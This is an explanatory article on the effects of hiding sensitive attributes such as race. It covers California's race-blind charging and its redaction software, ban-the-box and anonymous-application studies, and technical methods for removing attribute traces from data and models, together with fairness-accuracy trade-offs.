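Suppression already hides many figures on American Indians and Alaska Natives. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention withholds state and county death counts below ten from its public mortality database. If a disease kills 20 in every 100,000 people a year, a county would need about 50,000 residents from a group to expect ten deaths among them in a year. Few counties have that many Native residents, so an unusually high death rate among them can go unnoticed.

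Hiding one number often means hiding another. In this invented county, the agency wants to conceal the six Native deaths.

| Group | True deaths | Hiding only the small count | Final table |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Black | 37 | 37 | Withheld |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 6 | Withheld | Withheld |
| Total | 455 | 455 | 455 |

If the agency withholds only the count of six, a reader can recover it by subtracting the other groups' counts from the total. So the agency also withholds the Black count, and nobody outside the agency can compare either group's death rate with that of White residents. Merging the two groups into "other" would have much the same effect.

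School statistics have a similar gap. US states report a school's test results for a racial group only if the group has a minimum number of pupils, usually between 10 and 30. About 1% of public-school pupils are American Indian or Alaska Native, so a typical school of 500 has around five, and no results are reported for them. Schools on or near reservations have many more, so the gap mostly affects Native children elsewhere. The minimums exist both to protect privacy and because averages over a few pupils are unreliable, so relaxing the privacy rules would not make every hidden figure worth publishing.

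The National Congress of American Indians, which represents tribal governments, uses the phrase "Asterisk Nation" for people whose figures are often replaced by an asterisk. It also raised concerns about the noise in the 2020 census, because tribes use census counts to plan services and claim federal money, and an error of a few people matters in a small village. But a tribe can get a more accurate total by combining noisy counts from several villages or years, which it can't do with asterisks.

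## Field studies of decision-makers denied the attribute

Prosecutors, jurors and recruiters sometimes have to judge people from records that omit an attribute such as race. Most of these records are internal, and the organisation hides the attribute from its own staff but keeps the original, which it may show them later. The findings on how much the remaining text reveals and how people fill in what they can't see are also relevant to public releases. The safeguards carry over less well, because someone who downloads a public file has no unredacted copy to check a decision against.

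### California's two-stage review

In 2022, California passed a law to reduce unconscious bias in decisions about whom to prosecute. Since January 2025, the law has required prosecutors to make an initial decision on most cases without being told the suspect's race. The Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging* (2026), a ruling on who must pay for the procedure, describes how it works.

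Staff or software remove direct indications of the race of suspects, victims and witnesses from the narrative part of the police report. A prosecutor who doesn't know the removed facts reads the rest and decides whether to charge the suspect, but doesn't choose the charges. The same prosecutor then reviews the unredacted report and all the other evidence before making the final decision. If the two decisions differ, the prosecutor must record why, and the office must generally disclose the change and the explanation on request once the case is over.

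The blind decision is therefore a nonbinding record that others can compare with the final decision. Counties must also collect data on changed decisions and failed reviews, including the suspects' race, so they keep the attribute for auditing while hiding it from the prosecutor.

Offices may leave out homicides, hate crimes, gang crimes, domestic violence, sex crimes and fights caught on video, among others, so they need not apply the law to many of the most serious charges. Santa Clara County, which had to connect the redaction software to its case-management system, estimated its costs at about $2 million for the 2024–25 financial year, while Sutter County put its costs at about $39,000. The Commission ruled in August 2026 that the state must reimburse the counties.

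Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Justice*, illustrate the redaction with an invented report in which Lucy Johnson says that a Black man with brown hair and a black jacket assaulted her in Midtown. The software replaces her name with "Victim 1" throughout, and replaces the man's race, his hair colour and the neighbourhood with similar labels. It keeps the colour of the jacket. It also keeps everyone's sex, which can affect whether a fight looks mutual or one-sided.

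That software, bc1, relied mainly on lists of words and fixed patterns. Its successor, bc2, is a free program that uses language models instead. In early 2025, 29 of California's 58 counties reported using bc2. Seventeen used something else, seven didn't answer, and five said they weren't complying, including San Francisco, even though it had hosted one of the two pilots that led to the law.

### What the software misses

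*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) reports a test of bc2 by the team behind it. The team obtained 4,879 police reports from 42 states through public-records requests. The main test used 1,067 reports with longer narratives and no sign that an agency had already redacted anything.

The law requires offices to remove names, explicit mentions of race or ethnicity, and descriptions of skin colour. Redaction reduced the share of narratives containing at least one of these from 98.2% to 3.3%. bc2 is also meant to remove precise locations and more physical details, such as hairstyle and eye colour, and it missed at least one item on this wider list in 6.7% of narratives. The standard is strict, since a single missed word in a 10,000-word narrative counts as a failure.

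The first version of bc2 failed on 30% of narratives by the wider measure. It often missed abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. Walia and colleagues used the same reports to find and fix such errors and to measure the improvement, so the program may do somewhat worse on new reports. They used a second language model to look for misses and corrected its results with a human review of 103 documents.

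Seventeen offices reported completing 119,030 blind reviews in 2025, nearly half of them in Los Angeles. They had referred about 164,000 cases, so more than a quarter of referrals did not lead to a blind decision. Los Angeles gave no reasons for its 34,466 incomplete reviews. In the other offices, the most common reason, reported about 3,700 times, was that the prosecutor already knew about the case or had seen identifying information. Redaction software can do little when a prosecutor has already heard about the arrest from a police officer. Faulty redaction accounted for about 1,100 incomplete reviews.

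Walia and colleagues also report that offices found incomplete redaction in only 0.698% of the reports that bc2 processed. This looks too low, because the figure matches the office-level counts only if the total includes the 93,091 referrals from Los Angeles, which supplied no count of redaction failures. Without Los Angeles, the rate is about 1.6%, and in Contra Costa County it is nearly 4%. Even these rates include only the failures that a prosecutor noticed and reported.

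### Guessing race from a redacted report

Even perfect compliance with the law would leave clues to a person's race in the text. To measure these clues, Walia and colleagues had a language model, Grok 4.3, rate 1,445 reports for signs that the arrested person was or wasn't White. It gave separate scores for names, neighbourhoods, clothing, religion, vehicles and many other kinds of clue. A simple statistical model then used the scores to predict whether the person was non-White. The researchers imitated redaction by dropping the scores for clues that redaction would remove.

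| Information available to the model | Within-county AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything in the report | 0.821 |
| What remains under the legal minimum | 0.702 |
| What remains after also removing location and more physical description | 0.627 |
| Basic case facts, such as the alleged offence | 0.529 |

These figures compare arrested people only with others from the same county, because a prosecutor always knows the county a case comes from. Under the legal minimum, the model would rank a randomly chosen non-White person above a randomly chosen White person about 70% of the time.

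The researchers conclude that bc2's extra redactions remove 43.1% of the signal that the law leaves behind. The calculation treats the basic case facts as unavoidable, since nobody can make a charging decision without knowing the alleged crime:

(0.702 − 0.627) / (0.702 − 0.529) = 0.075 / 0.173 ≈ 43.4%.

Rounding explains the small difference, since AUCs that round to these three figures could give anything from 42.8% to 43.9%. Measured the same way, but with the full report as the baseline, the legal minimum removes about 41% of the avoidable signal, the extra redactions remove another 26%, and a third is left. These estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence intervals for the AUCs of 0.702 and 0.627 overlap slightly.

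No prosecutor took part in this test, and the statistical model never read a redacted report. The figures assume that redaction works perfectly, and they could be off in either direction. Names may have influenced Grok's scores for clothing, which would make redaction look less effective than it is. Some agencies had already blacked out names before releasing their reports, which would make the full reports look less revealing than the ones prosecutors receive. The sample also doesn't match California's population well. Hispanic people are the state's largest ethnic group, but about 55% of the arrested people were White and 36% were Black, leaving 9% for everyone else.

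In the earlier pilot, a member of the research team who knew the office's unredacted reports tried to tell which redacted ones involved a Black suspect. The AUC was 0.65 for reports read one at a time and 0.70 for reports read in pairs. A model given only the alleged offences reached 0.63, and one trained on the redacted reports reached 0.75. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues take these results as a sign that the redaction came close to the practical limit for a human reader. They accept that a prosecutor might notice clues their colleague missed, and a prosecutor who has read thousands of reports from one city has had far more practice.

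Some of the remaining clues are deliberate. Walia and colleagues would keep a victim's words in African-American Vernacular English, for example, because a prosecutor may need the exact statement. They also warn that where most suspects come from one disadvantaged group, a prosecutor may assume that every redacted suspect belongs to it and treat them all equally badly.

### Whether charging decisions changed

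Hiding race can change decisions only if race was affecting them. The pilot that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe ran from 2019 to 2020 in an office they don't name. It must be San Francisco's, because the Computational Policy Lab's *Blind Charging* lists San Francisco and Yolo County as the pilot offices, and Yolo didn't start until 2021. Each day, the software selected up to 20 felony cases at random for blind review. But a supervisor could reassign them and prosecutors could skip the review, so the comparison wasn't fully randomised. Prosecutors completed just over 400 reviews.

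| Suspect | Charged after a blind review | Charged without one |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 47% | 53% |
| Black | 52% | 56% |
| Hispanic | 68% | 51% |
| White | 55% | 49% |
| All | 57% | 52% |

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues call the differences generally small, which understates the 17-point rise for Hispanic suspects, whose two confidence intervals don't overlap. After adjusting for the alleged crime, the suspect's history and the individual prosecutor, the researchers found no statistically significant effect overall or for any group. But the adjusted estimate is compatible with blind review cutting or raising the odds of a charge by 40%. The pilot therefore can't rule out an effect, though it does show that an office can run the procedure.

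A null result would also be unsurprising in this office. After similar adjustments, the researchers found no significant difference in how it treated White suspects and Black or Hispanic suspects across six years of earlier decisions.

Prosecutors changed their decisions between the two stages in about a third of the 416 cases. They dropped 95 that they had initially favoured charging and charged 49 that they had initially favoured dismissing. At the second review, prosecutors see the photographs, videos and later police reports at the same time as the suspect's race, so the changes don't show that race swayed them. Comparing how often decisions change for each racial group, using the data that California counties now have to collect, would be more informative.

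In *County DA pilots race-blind charging algorithm* (Route Fifty, 2021), Yolo County district attorney Jeff Reisig said his office had seen no evidence that prosecutors changed their decisions after learning the suspect's race. The researchers had not yet published any results from Yolo. Few reversals would be weak evidence anyway, because prosecutors have to explain each one in writing and so have a reason to avoid them. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their own data, where prosecutors favoured charging in 68% of cases at the blind stage but charged only 57% in the end, perhaps because "probably charge" felt like the safer first answer.

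Studies elsewhere give mixed evidence on whether there is much bias to remove. A study of 36,659 people in the US federal system, cited by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, traced much of the sentencing gap between Black and White defendants to prosecutors' initial charges, especially those that carry mandatory minimum sentences. By contrast, Robertson, Baughman and Wright (2019), in *Race and Class*, gave 467 prosecutors invented cases in which the defendant's race varied at random, and detected no effect on charging. That design rules out hidden differences between cases, but prosecutors may behave differently when they know they are being studied and no real defendant faces prison.

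Grand juries in Texas offer a natural experiment. They decide whether felony cases go ahead, and they see the defendant's name but not the defendant. Hoekstra, Oh and Tangvatcharapong (2023), in *Are juries racially discriminatory?*, studied more than 250,000 cases from Harris County, which includes Houston. Some Black defendants had names common among Black people, while others had names that would lead jurors to assume they were White.

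Cases against Black defendants with recognisably Black names went ahead 0.8 percentage points more often than cases against White defendants that were equally likely to end in conviction. For Black defendants with typically White names, the difference was 0.9 points. Since the gap was no smaller when jurors probably thought the defendant was White, their beliefs about the defendant's race are unlikely to have caused it. In the 2025 version of the study, Hoekstra and colleagues estimate that racial bias explains at most 0.3% of the gap in felony convictions between Black and White people. The study is strong evidence about grand jurors in one county, but weaker evidence about prosecutors, who have already chosen which cases the jurors see.

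A randomised trial of race-blind charging should provide a better answer. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a plan to assign about 49,000 cases at five sites to blind or ordinary review. The main outcome is whether blind review narrows the difference in charging rates between Black or Hispanic people and everyone else. They also planned to measure how long the reviews take and whether prosecutors charge more people overall, for instance because a report without names arouses less sympathy.

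Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently concluded, but the team had published no results by early December. Even if the trial finds no effect, blind review may still have reduced the gap. The researchers calculated an 81% chance of detecting an effect if the initial gap was 2.75 points and blind review removed 90% of it. If blind review removed only half the gap, a trial of the planned size would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect.

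### When employers can't see criminal records

Withholding a fact can also widen a racial gap if decision-makers use race to guess the fact. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means judging someone by their group's average because information about the individual is missing.

Suppose an employer has 100 Black applicants, 20 of whom have criminal convictions, and 100 White applicants, 10 of whom do. If the application form asks about convictions, the employer calls back everyone without one, which is 80 Black and 90 White applicants. If a law then removes the question, and the employer rejects anyone whose chance of having a conviction seems to be above 15%, it will call back all the White applicants and none of the Black applicants. The gap in callback rates grows from 10 percentage points to 100. The change helps the 10 White applicants with convictions and hurts the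 80 Black applicants without them.

"Ban the box" laws bar employers from asking about criminal records with a tick-box on job application forms. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested the effect of these laws by sending about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the laws came into force. They varied whether the applicants had a felony conviction and whether their names suggested they were Black or white.

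According to J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, employers that asked about criminal convictions called back 8.2% of applicants with a conviction and 13.4% of those without one. The next table covers the companies that removed the question to comply with the law.

| | Black applicants called back | White applicants called back | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
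| Before the law | 10.7% | 11.5% | 0.8 points |
| After the law | 10.4% | 14.8% | 4.4 points |

White applicants' relative advantage in callbacks rose from 7% to 43%, mostly because their own callback rate rose. Hiding convictions should have helped applicants with convictions in both groups, but the average callback rate for Black applicants didn't rise. This suggests that Black applicants without convictions lost callbacks, as in the example.

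Employers also guessed badly about who had a criminal record. Some of the fictitious applicants had a GED, a certificate for people who didn't finish high school. Having one predicts a criminal record much better than race does, but employers ignored it. Agan and Starr conclude that employers were acting on exaggerated impressions of how conviction rates differ by race, which looks more like stereotyping than careful use of statistics.

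Studies of actual employment differ on who benefits from ban-the-box laws. The Washington Examiner's *Study: 'Ban the Box' Can Increase Racial Discrimination* describes two of them. Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger found that the laws helped low-skilled Black workers and probably harmed women, who are less likely to have convictions. Jennifer Doleac found that Black and Hispanic men without college degrees became less likely to have a job. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Do ban-the-box policies increase racial discrimination in hiring?* interprets the research as showing that the laws help people with criminal records but increase stereotyping.

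Agan and Starr's evidence is the most convincing on how employers respond to applications, because the researchers controlled what each application contained. It can't show how many people ended up in work. The mechanism could also operate in public data. If a publisher deletes a sensitive column such as diagnosis but leaves race in the file, users have the same reason to guess diagnosis from race.

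Race-blind charging hides race itself from prosecutors, so they can't use it to guess at missing facts unless the remaining text reveals it. Experiments with anonymous job applications are a closer comparison.

### Anonymous job applications

Germany's anti-discrimination agency commissioned a trial of anonymous job applications at five companies, including Deutsche Post and L'Oréal, and three public employers. The Local's *No-name job letters 'help women and migrants'* (2012) reports that the trial covered 8,500 applications without names, ages or genders, and that women and foreigners were more likely to get an interview when they applied this way.

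Candidates who get an interview still have to be hired, and the interview reveals most of what the application hid. Rinne (2014), in *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, warns that a recruiter who discriminates may do so at the interview instead, although anonymity may still raise the rate of job offers to minority candidates. California's second review raises a similar problem, but prosecutors have to explain a change of mind, which recruiters usually don't have to do.

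*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports an experiment with the French public employment service, which sent candidates' CVs to firms that were hiring. Firms that agreed to take part received either ordinary or anonymous CVs, at random. Those that received anonymous CVs were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates.

Behaghel and colleagues offer two complementary explanations. Recruiters who know that a candidate belongs to a minority may make allowances for weaknesses in the CV. For example, they might attribute a two-year gap in employment to discrimination by other employers and mark the candidate down less than they would if the name were hidden. The firms that volunteered may also have been the ones most inclined to make such allowances, so anonymity mainly took away favourable treatment. Firms that discriminated against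 minorities had less reason to sign up, so the experiment can't show how anonymity would have affected their decisions.

Prosecutors might make similar allowances. A prosecutor who knows that a suspect is Black and lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood may give less weight to a string of minor arrests, but bc2 hides both facts at the first stage. The prosecutor can restore the allowance at the second review, but only by reversing a recorded decision. California's law applies to every prosecutor's office, but the offices in the randomised trial joined by choice and could withdraw, so, as in France, those with the most bias to remove may be missing from the results.

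## Removing an attribute's traces from a dataset

Sensitive attributes can still be revealed after they are deleted, for example by the district column in the lender's file or by the wording of a police report. A publisher can also alter the remaining data so that it reveals less about the attribute. If this worked completely, nobody who had only the released data could guess the attribute, and no model trained on the data could use a proxy for it. The publisher also has to keep the information that users need and check whether the removal worked.

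### The privacy funnel

*From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, a paper from 2014, states the aim as an optimisation problem. Let A be the hidden attribute, X the other columns, and T the altered version of X that the publisher releases. The publisher looks for a rule for turning X into T, possibly with some randomness, that will

minimise I(A; T) subject to I(X; T) ≥ r.

Here I(A; T) is the mutual information between A and T. It measures the leakage in bits, which is 0.28 if the lender releases exact districts. I(X; T), the mutual information between X and T, measures how much of the original data survives, and r is the lowest value of I(X; T) the publisher will accept.

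If the lender reports the wrong district for a random quarter of applicants, the applicants reported in district 1 are 65% G instead of 80%, and the leakage falls to 0.07 bits. But the information about where people live also falls, from 1 bit to 0.19 bits. With only two districts, the lender can't hide the group completely without destroying all the information about location.

More detailed data can allow a better solution. Suppose there is a third district of the same size, where half the applicants belong to G. If the lender merges districts 1 and 2 and keeps district 3 separate, both published areas are half G. The release keeps 0.92 of the original 1.58 bits about location and reveals nothing about whether an applicant belongs to G. *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) calls this perfect privacy.

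The released data may still be useless, for instance if loan defaults differ only between districts 1 and 2. The funnel counts every bit of information about X equally. A publisher who knows the task can instead require a minimum of I(Y; T), the information the released data contains about the outcome Y, but the data may then be less useful for other tasks.

### Averaging within balanced clusters

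*Fair and Private Data Preprocessing through Microaggregation* (González-Zelaya, Salas and colleagues, 2024) describes Fair-MDAV, a method for ordinary tables. Microaggregation sorts similar records into clusters and replaces their values with the cluster's average. Fair-MDAV also keeps the mix of groups in every cluster nearly the same as in the whole file. The table shows the method applied to eight invented applicants, four from each of two groups, using clusters of four.

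| Income (£000) | Group | Past decision | Published income | Published decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | H | Approved | 45 | Approved |
| 50 | H | Approved | 45 | Approved |
| 40 | G | Approved | 45 | Approved |
| 30 | G | Refused | 45 | Approved |
| 36 | H | Approved | 25 | Approved |
| 24 | H | Refused | 25 | Refused |
| 22 | G | Refused | 25 | Approved |
| 18 | G | Refused | 25 | Refused |

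The software starts with the applicant earning 60, whose income is furthest from the average of 35. It puts that applicant in a cluster with the nearest other member of H and the two nearest members of G, then repeats this with the remaining records. If too few records are left to fill a balanced cluster, it drops them. Finally, it replaces each remaining income with its cluster's average.

Finally, the software compares past decisions within each cluster. If G's approval rate is less than τ times H's, it changes refusals in G to approvals until the rate reaches that level. In this example, with τ = 1, it changes one decision in each cluster, which raises G's approval rate from 25% to 75%, the same as H's. The software can instead change approvals in H to refusals, but González-Zelaya and colleagues find this harder to justify ethically because it only takes approvals away.

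Before the change, income predicted group with an AUC of 0.81. Published income predicts it with an AUC of 0.5, because both clusters are half G. This is t-closeness applied to the group column, and anyone who has that column can verify it by counting. But González-Zelaya and colleagues leave the column in the table and don't test whether an outsider could recover it if it were deleted. When τ is below 1, the published decisions could still reveal some information about group membership.

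They tested the effect on models by altering training records from Adult and leaving the test records unchanged. With clusters of ten, the selection-rate gap between men and women was 0.02, and accuracy was 79%. Predicting a low income for everyone would be about 76% accurate, because that share of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, and would leave no gap. A differentially private method used for comparison was 75–76% accurate, no better than this constant prediction. Most of Fair-MDAV's loss of accuracy came from the averaging, since the fairest models were more than 84% accurate when the researchers changed only the decisions.

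### Training against an adversary

Averaging makes little sense for photographs, where clues to an attribute are spread across thousands of pixels. Researchers instead train one neural network to alter the data while training another to detect the attribute. In *Protecting Sensitive Attributes via Generative Adversarial Networks*, Rezaei, Xiao and colleagues (2018) built a version that alters data before publication.

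They began by training two classifiers on original data, one for the useful task and one for the hidden attribute. They then froze both and trained a generator, a network that turns an item x into an altered version x′, to minimise

realism loss + α[task loss − λ · attribute loss] + β · max(0, ‖x′ − x‖ − c).

The realism loss is high when another network can distinguish altered items from real ones. The bracketed expression rewards the generator when the task classifier is right and the attribute classifier is wrong, and λ sets how much the attribute classifier's errors count. The last term penalises changes larger than c.

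In one test, the task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and the hidden attribute was whether the digit was greater than 5. After the alteration, the task classifier was still right 95% of the time, while the attribute classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 12.5%. But the attribute has only two possible values, so an outsider who reversed the attribute classifier's guesses would be right 87.5% of the time.

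The objective encourages this. Rezaei and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the generator does best by making every item look as if it had the opposite attribute. The classifier is then always wrong, but the data leak as much as before. A publisher who wants to hide a two-valued attribute should aim for chance-level guesses rather than wrong ones.

Rezaei and colleagues also tried two new attribute classifiers, which scored 44% and 46%. They had trained these on original images too, so the test doesn't cover an outsider who trains a classifier on altered images. They propose running the generator on people's phones, so anyone with the app could feed it digits or faces with known attributes and train a classifier on the output.

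### Tests with a fresh predictor

Other designs keep retraining the adversary as the data change, so reversing its answers no longer reveals the attribute. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed that this kind of training can still leave the attribute in a representation, the list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text or image. After adversarial removal, they could still recover writers' demographic attributes from text representations.

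A predictor's failure to recover an attribute from a dataset is weak evidence that the attribute's traces are gone, because the predictor may be the wrong kind or badly trained. Suppose that in an altered income column, every member of group H has the value 50, while half of group G has 40 and the other half has 60. Both groups average 50, so a linear formula fitted to the column gives everyone the same chance of belonging to G. But a rule that assigns people with the value 50 to H and everyone else to G classifies every person correctly.

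What matters is the best possible predictor. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares it gets right in the two groups, is

½(1 + D),

where D is the distance that t-closeness uses for plain categories, measured between the two groups' released values. In this example D is 1, so perfect guessing is possible. Only D = 0 rules out guessing better than chance, and each predictor that someone tries gives only a lower limit on what others could achieve. In a small table of clusters, a publisher can calculate D by counting. In a file of neural representations, almost every record is unique, so the publisher has to estimate D or rely on a proof.

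Recent research calls this kind of removal concept erasure. The earliest methods are linear, like the subtraction that Kim and colleagues used on chest X-ray networks. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) points out that linear methods protect only against linear predictors, and that later nonlinear methods offer limited guarantees. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes nonlinear removal as largely an open problem. It also criticizes some methods for learning invertible functions, which someone could in principle undo to recover the attribute.

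*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) used a tougher test than earlier studies. It trained ten new predictors on each method's output, three neural networks and seven versions of another nonlinear classifier, and reported the highest accuracy among them. The test found sensitive information that earlier adversaries had missed, mainly because those adversaries had been hard to train. The paper adds that the two groups' representations have to overlap, because an outsider may be able to reverse a method that only shuffles records between groups.

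*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026) derives guarantees against nonlinear predictors. Its method makes the representation independent of the attribute while keeping enough information to rebuild the original once the attribute is added back. The proof improves on testing one adversary after another, but it assumes that training achieved independence, which a publisher can only estimate from a sample.

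### The cost of equal selection rates

If a removal method did succeed completely, the released data would look the same for both groups. Any decision based only on those data would then select equal shares of each. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that this has a cost whenever the groups' true outcome rates differ:

error rate in G + error rate in H ≥ |true rate in G − true rate in H|.

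Suppose 40% of group G and 70% of group H are qualified for a loan. A lender that approves 55% of each group must wrongly approve at least 15 of every 100 people in G and wrongly refuse at least 15 of every 100 in H.

| Share approved in both groups | Lowest possible error in G | Lowest possible error in H | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 30 points | 30 points |
| 55% | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 70% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
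| 80% | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The two groups' error rates always add up to at least 30 points, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more, as *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes. If removal is incomplete and leaves a selection-rate gap of 10 points, the minimum falls to 20 points. These minimums apply to total error. A model trained on the original data also makes mistakes, so removal may add less error than these figures.

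The bound on total errors depends on the sizes of the groups. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) extends the result to numerical predictions. It shows that the overall error is at least the smaller group's share multiplied by the earth mover's distance between the groups' outcomes. If G makes up 10% of applicants, the overall error rate can be as low as 3%. But to reach that minimum, the lender has to approve 70% of both groups, which puts all the errors in G. A lender that looks only at overall accuracy could miss that it misjudges 30% of the applicants in G.

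### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

Zhao and Gordon's theorem holds for whatever outcomes a researcher uses, but the errors it counts are real-world mistakes only if those outcomes are true.

The lender's file shows that loan officers approved 40% of applicants from G and 70% from H. Suppose that 55% of each group would have repaid, and that the officers wrongly refused 15 of every 100 applicants from G and wrongly approved 15 of every 100 from H. A perfect model would approve 55% of each group. Measured against the file, it would appear to be wrong about 15% of each group, and these errors would add up to exactly the 30 points in the theorem, even though every one of them would correct a mistake by the officers.

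The arithmetic is the same, but the loss is real, if the outcome is a disease that laboratory tests have confirmed in 40% of G and 70% of H. A hospital that treats 55% of each group then leaves at least 15 of every 100 people in H ill and untreated.

The lender can't distinguish these cases using the file alone and would need outside evidence, such as repayment records for loans it granted regardless of the officers' opinion. Even an accurate label may reflect injustice. If employers underpay women, a census that records their low incomes is still correct, and a publisher who changes those incomes makes the data worse for studying pay. The same change might be reasonable in data that a company uses to decide whom to promote.

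González-Zelaya and colleagues measured accuracy for Fair-MDAV against the original labels, so if those labels are biased, the results overstate how much accuracy is lost by correcting the data. The researchers also note that changing recorded outcomes may conflict with the accuracy principle in EU data-protection law, though they argue that the law no longer applies once the data are anonymous.

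### Private synthesis followed by correction

González-Zelaya and colleagues argue that differential privacy can't be used for this kind of correction, because it typically protects answers to individual queries. *SAFES* (Giddens, Lang and Liu, 2024) avoids this limitation by generating differentially private synthetic records, then altering them to make them fairer. Because the second step uses only the synthetic records, the publisher can try several levels of correction without increasing ε.

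In the main version, AIM generates the records and a second program changes their outcomes and other columns, but not the group column. The program looks for the smallest overall change to the data that keeps the ratio between any two groups' rates for each outcome within η of 1 and limits how much individual records change. For Adult, Giddens and colleagues let the program lower a person's income with a probability of at most 10% and shift their age by a decade with a probability of at most 5%. It could not move anyone's education by more than one stage.

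Models trained on the resulting Adult data were about 80% accurate. For ε between roughly 0.05 and 1, the synthetic data resembled the original by several measures, and models trained on it had narrower gaps between groups. At very small values of ε, the noise narrowed the gaps by itself but left the data of little use. The noise could also make it impossible to meet both conditions. On COMPAS, about 30% of attempts failed at the two smallest values of ε with the stricter fairness setting.

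Both programs slow down sharply as columns are added, so Giddens and colleagues used only four columns plus income from the Adult dataset. For larger tables, they tried a neural generator followed by reweighing. On the German credit file, the selection-rate gap between men and women shrank from 19 points to 2, but accuracy fell from 76% to 57%. About 70% of the applicants in that file are good credit risks, so approving everyone would be more accurate and leave no gap. Most of the accuracy loss came from the generator, since accuracy was only 61% without privacy noise.

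Giddens and colleagues acknowledge that some differences in outcomes between groups are genuine. They assume that the differences in their data would disappear after accounting for relevant factors such as years of schooling, but the main version of SAFES equalises the groups' outcome rates without checking that assumption. Like Fair-MDAV, it keeps the group column, and the researchers don't test whether anyone could infer that column from the others.

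### What fairer models reveal

Outsiders who see only a model's predictions may still infer the attribute, but training the model to treat groups alike can make this harder. In *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022), an outsider sees a model's yes-or-no decision about a person and guesses their race or sex. The paper proves that the outsider's balanced accuracy can't exceed

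½(1 + selection-rate gap).

The lender's 60-point gap lets an outsider guess the attribute with up to 80% accuracy, the same as guessing from the district. With no gap, the outsider's guesses are no better than chance. Aalmoes and colleagues confirmed this on census records, where training a model for equal selection rates reduced the accuracy of guesses about sex from 58% to about 50%. The model's own accuracy fell by 15% on the census records and by 5% on a file of medical spending.

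Equalising error rates doesn't give the same protection. A perfect model makes no errors in either group, but if it approves 40% of G and 70% of H, an outsider can still use its decisions to guess a person's group with 65% accuracy.

An earlier paper by the same team, *DIKAIOS* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022), found that fairness training helped the outsider only sometimes, depending on the minority's share of the data. One of its two training methods equalised predictions among people with the same true outcome, which may partly explain why its results differ from the later paper's.

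Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, studied models that detect whether a person in a photograph is smiling. They trained the original model on data in which one gender outnumbered the other nine to one, then trained a fairer version and tried to infer gender from each. The table gives the accuracy of those guesses.

| Information available to the outsider | Original model | Fairer model | Both models |
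|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 56.5% | 47.5% | 75.2% |
| Internal representation | 83.4% | 82.9% | 87.6% |

Fairness training removed most of the information about gender from the model's predictions but almost none from its internal representation. An organisation that shares a fairer model's internal features, for example so that a partner can build on them, therefore reveals nearly as much about gender as it would have without the training.

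The last column shows a new leak, which arises because fairness training moves the two groups' scores in different directions. If a lender raises most scores in G and lowers most in H, anyone who sees an applicant's old and new scores can guess the group from the change. Tian and colleagues suggest that an outsider could save a service's predictions over time, or report a bias and wait for the company to fix it. The size of the leak varies widely. On FairFace, another set of faces, comparing the predictions raised accuracy only from 52% to 53%.

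An outsider who knows how a model was made fair can also use that knowledge to infer sensitive attributes, according to work by Ferry and colleagues that Aalmoes and colleagues cite. If the outsider's guesses imply approval rates of 50% and 60% for two groups, but the rates must be equal, some of the guesses must be wrong.

A company can limit the first leak by withdrawing the old model or publishing decisions without scores. Tian and colleagues also tried training with differential privacy at ε = 0.85. This reduced the accuracy of guesses based on both models' predictions from 75% to 57%, and of guesses based on both representations from 88% to 67%. However, it also made the models worse at recognising smiles.

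## Keeping the attribute under restricted access

Fair-MDAV, SAFES and training against an adversary all use the group column to hide its traces, so somebody has to hold that column first. An organisation can instead keep it, withhold it from the staff and models that make decisions, and let only an auditor use it. California's counties already do this with suspects' race. Whether this works better than deleting the column depends on what an auditor can do with it and who else might get hold of it.

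### Why auditors want the column

Deletion leaves proxies behind, like the clues to race in the redacted nursing notes. The acne experiment showed that a model doesn't always use such proxies, but deletion can't guarantee equal treatment. It also doesn't protect a company from suspicion. Hamman, Chen and Dutta note in *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (2022) that critics accused the Apple Card of giving women lower credit limits than equally qualified men, although its model had not explicitly used gender in training. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

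The next premise, that nobody can measure bias without knowing who belongs to which group, is nearly true for decisions already made. The alternatives are estimated labels or strong assumptions, such as the one that let an auditor work out the lender's approval rates from two districts. But a researcher can test how employers respond to race without labelling any real person, by sending them fictitious applications, as Agan and Starr did.

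Correcting bias usually requires group labels too. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) reports that every correction algorithm in three popular toolkits, from IBM, Microsoft and Google, requires the true group labels. Some other methods work without group labels by retraining a model to do better on the records where it makes the largest errors, assuming that those records belong to disadvantaged groups. That assumption fails if the model is trained on biased decisions, because a model that perfectly reproduces the decisions of prejudiced loan officers has no errors to correct.

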